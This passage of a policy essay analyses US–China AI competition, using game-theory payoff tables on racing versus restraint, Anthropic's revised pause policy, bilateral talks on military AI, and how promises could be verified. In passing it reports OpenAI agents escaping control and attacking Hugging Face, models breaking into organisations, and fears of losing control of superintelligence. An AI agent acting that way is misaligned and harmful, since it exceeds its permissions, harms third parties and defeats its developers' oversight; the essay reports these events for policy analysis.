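Open release is probably a larger part of the explanation. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all let people download the weights of their models. Once people have downloaded a model, the company cannot monitor its use, fix it or recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. Mistral told the news agency AFP, whose report NDTV carried, that the index did not suit how it develops models. That objection is fair for some of the headings, but a company that cannot recall a model has more reason to test it thoroughly before release.

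Company size explains less of the difference in scores. Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies but scored no better than Z.ai, which, like DeepSeek and Mistral, is much smaller than Google and can afford fewer safety staff.

Nine companies are too few to separate these causes statistically, but the comparison with Mistral suggests that a company can be open, behind and uncommunicative in any political system. A country's political system probably matters more for what happens after a failure. Hugging Face could publicly accuse an unknown attacker, METR could publish an unwelcome account of OpenAI's agents, and senators could start an inquiry. A Chinese company in OpenAI's position would have had to satisfy the regulator and hardly anyone else.

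### What missing disclosures mean

DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. It may well do so, and SemiAnalysis warned that the lack of a published result does not prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. A Chinese company also has less reason to make public promises when its regulator sets the rules and may change them next year. An executive who announced that he would stop at a certain danger threshold could seem to be telling the party how to manage a strategic industry.

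The same caution applies to American disclosures, because a company can describe its safeguards at length and still fail to isolate 1,200 agents. The reports on the Hugging Face attack are persuasive mainly because outsiders helped investigate it.

Secrecy still does harm, even if Chinese developers are privately careful. Other laboratories cannot learn from an accident they never hear about, and a user who downloads a model cannot tell which dangers its maker looked for. An American official who sees no safety results from a Chinese laboratory cannot tell whether it is careful, and may assume the worst.

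## Whether a rival's lack of restraint justifies racing

A rival's lack of restraint doesn't always justify racing. Karp advises America to press on because its adversaries will, but an American official who assumes the worst about Chinese laboratories still has to decide whether to race them. A simple game shows when racing is justified.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states can each restrain themselves or proceed with some form of human-like AI, and neither knows what the other will choose. A state gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 0 if it restrains itself while the other proceeds. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains itself. People disagree about the payoffs for proceeding alone and for both proceeding, so the table gives three versions.

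| Version | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Proceed alone | Both proceed | Restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | if q is above one half |
| Decisive prize | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | never |
| Dangerous race | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | always |

A state that restrains itself expects 3q, because it gets 3 with probability q and otherwise nothing. If the prize is modest, a state that proceeds expects 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who would rather catch a deer together but settle for hares if they doubt each other. The better choice here depends on what a state believes about its rival, so good evidence that China's rulers lack scruples could change what the United States ought to do.

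If the prize is decisive and q is the probability that the rival holds back, proceeding is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, while holding back is worth 3q. Proceeding is therefore better whatever q is. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The rival's ethics are irrelevant to the choice, because a state would proceed even if it were sure that its rival would hold back.

In the dangerous race, proceeding is worth 2q − (1 − q), or 3q − 1, which is always less than the 3q that holding back is worth. A state should hold back even if it knows that its rival won't, because a race would harm it more than falling behind.

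Ethics is also only one influence on q. An unscrupulous dictator who believes the race is dangerous has the same selfish reason to hold back as an elected president. A democracy that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage will be tempted to proceed, however much its citizens care about dignity.

### Which version fits AI

The prize is decisive if the leader can control what it builds and nobody can catch up. That might happen if AI became so good at AI research that a lead of a few months kept growing. Trump seems to expect something like this. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters on 20 November 2026, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.)

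So far, leads in AI have been short. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro only about eight months behind the best American models, and anyone can download it. If leads stay this short, winning the race would bring only a modest advantage. But past leads are weak evidence about a level of ability that no developer has reached.

The race is dangerous if developers in a hurry lose control of their systems, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Wang is helping to build such systems, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, though warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it.

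The payoff of 0 for restraining alone in a dangerous race assumes that a disaster is less likely with one racer than with two. Suppose instead that a runaway AI would hurt everyone equally, whoever built it. Every outcome except joint restraint then pays −1. If the rival restrains itself with probability q, restraint is worth 3q − (1 − q), or 4q − 1, while proceeding is worth −1. Restraint is still better if there is any chance that the rival will restrain itself, and no worse if there is none.

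Advocates of racing have a better objection: losing to a dictatorship could be worse than a dangerous race. Suppose holding back alone has a payoff of −2, and q is the probability that the rival also holds back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 5q − 2 and proceeding 3q − 1, so restraint is better only when q is above one half. In this argument, a rival's regime matters because of what it would do with powerful AI after winning, and its scruples about building the AI hardly matter. The surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang gives some idea of what such a regime might do. But the objection assumes that the winner would still control its AI, which people who fear a dangerous race doubt.

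The case for racing also depends on the kind of human-like AI. China restricts companion services more than any American state does, and it gives up some revenue but no security. An army that alone refuses autonomous weapons may lose battles to an enemy that jams its remotely controlled drones, so the advantage of having such weapons may be close to decisive. There is no race in riot control, because one country's police robots give another country no reason to buy its own.

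### How the claim can make itself true

Suppose the prize is modest and each state puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60 per cent. Restraint has an expected value of 1.8 and proceeding 1.6, so both hold back. Then speeches about ruthless rivals persuade one of them that the chance is only 40 per cent. Restraint is now worth 1.2 and proceeding 1.4, so it proceeds. Its rival notices, lowers its own estimate and proceeds too. Each ends up with 1 instead of 3, and each can point to the other's laboratories as proof that it was right, even though both were holding back before the speeches.

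Something similar probably happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the United States. The United States built a thousand Minuteman missiles anyway, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than it did. Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their humiliation over Cuba in 1962, so the American programme was at most part of the cause of the Soviet buildup.

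American officials now talk about Chinese AI in a similar way. Frudd quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as telling CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". Bessent concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His premise was wrong, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations that year. A Chinese planner who heard the interview would have learned that the United States intended to speed up because of China, and could reasonably have advised his superiors to do the same.

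This mechanism works only if the prize is modest. If the prize is decisive, both sides will proceed regardless of what anyone says in speeches, so it is a mistake to blame the speeches.

### Anthropic's pledge and the calls to slow down

The same reasoning applies between companies in one democracy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are also American.

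A company with this policy holds back only when it would lose little by doing so alone. If two companies have the policy and one is a month ahead, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if both think their next models are unsafe and would gladly stop together. One defence of the change is that a careful company that stops alone may leave the frontier to careless ones. This is fair if its pause would not slow the others, but the old pledge at least gave competitors a reason to think somebody would stop.

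In September Amodei tried to change what competitors would do with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that month that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators too, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns.

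OpenAI's pauses that summer fit poorly with the case for racing. The company stopped part of its training after the Hugging Face attack without any promise from China or its American competitors. It acted as if an agent that escapes control is mainly a problem for its own developer, which is how a company would act in a dangerous race.

Trump was not persuaded. When he met Xi at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he told Fox News that he could accept reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This second objection does not depend on what China does.

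In public, Xi Jinping called for more restraint on AI than Donald Trump did. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Four days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and was ready to keep talking to Washington, as Xinhua's Japanese service reported. In November, asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries, his colleague Mao Ning rejected ideological dividing lines and "closed and exclusive" blocs in AI, according to China News Service.

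None of these statements included an offer to slow China's own development. China is behind, so it would gain from an American slowdown whether or not it cared about safety. Its support for restraint is therefore weak evidence about q, much as its support for a ban on autonomous weapons is weak evidence of what its army will do.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, held during trade consultations, as candid and constructive.

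After Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and China announced regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI".

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

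Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details about this change of course.

Bessent was more specific about weapons. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer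 China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but its description of that exchange does not mention weapons.

The agreement Bessent described is ambiguous. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. On the looser reading, an officer could order an attack on a city's defences and leave a thousand drones to pick their own targets. Nobody has defined "major" either. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

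The agreement has a precedent. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to trust the other much, because a machine that starts a war by mistake endangers the side that owns it. For decisions of that size, each state is better off restraining itself whatever the other does, which makes the promises more believable and less of a concession.

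Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". But three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A government can cooperate on battlefield accidents and race for general AI without contradiction, since the incentives differ. But the other side also learns from each new restriction what to expect in the race.

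United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published any result by the start of December. As of 28 November, neither had explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

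### Trust, cheating and the chance of catching it

Sceptics of such talks can point to the Soviet Union, which expanded its germ weapons programme just as it signed the treaty banning them. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary under President Carter, complained in 1979 that the Soviet Union built more weapons whether the United States built or cut back. However good its intentions, a state that trusts such a rival gets 0 while the rival gets the prize.

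Inspection can. Take the decisive prize, where proceeding was always better, and suppose each side has a probability d of catching the other in time to respond. If it does, it proceeds as well, and both get 1. Cheating a restrained rival is now worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, instead of 4. Holding back while the other cheats is worth d instead of 0. Working this through, restraint becomes the better choice when q is above (1 − d)/2d:

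- If d is one third or less, no value of q is high enough, so both sides race.
- If d is one half, q must be above one half, as with the modest prize.
- If d is 80 per cent, q needs to be above only one in eight.

Good inspection can therefore replace most of the trust. With an 80 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, the United States could hold back even if it thought China's rulers were very likely to cheat. But catching a cheat in time is difficult. American and British leaders learned of the Soviet programme almost eighteen years after it expanded.

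For AI, the chance of catching a cheat depends heavily on what the two sides promise.

| Promise | What the other side could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| To test models before release | The released model, especially if anyone can download it | Models that a laboratory keeps for its own use |
| To limit very large training runs | Chip sales, new data centres and their use of electricity | What the chips are computing, and chips the rival makes itself |
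| To report serious incidents | Alerts, against what victims and outside researchers say | Accidents that harm nobody outside the laboratory |
| To keep humans in charge of major military operations | Published orders and doctrine | The software in the weapons, and how long anyone considered a target |

Tests of released models are the easiest place to start, because neither side has to let the other inspect its laboratories. CAISI has already tested DeepSeek's models without China's help. Officials from both countries could run the same tests on the same downloadable model and compare results. They would learn whether they measure danger the same way before either had to trust the other's claims about anything secret.

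Limits on training are harder to verify. When an American company sells Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, the US government has some record of how many went there. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to build their own chips, and Trump said on 20 November that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, China would make them itself. Export controls may slow China down, but they leave the United States with a less reliable count of Chinese chips.

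*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. Inspectors would therefore do more good by reporting how careful a rival is than by reporting how far ahead it is.

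China could also catch an American breach more easily than the United States could catch a Chinese one. Chinese officials can read American court records, congressional hearings, audits and complaints from former employees, while American officials have far fewer such sources in China. This difference gives democracies a better reason for caution than the supposed moral indifference of closed societies. In return for restraint, democracies could therefore ask China for access to data centres and test results, which inspectors can check whatever the country's rulers believe about human dignity.
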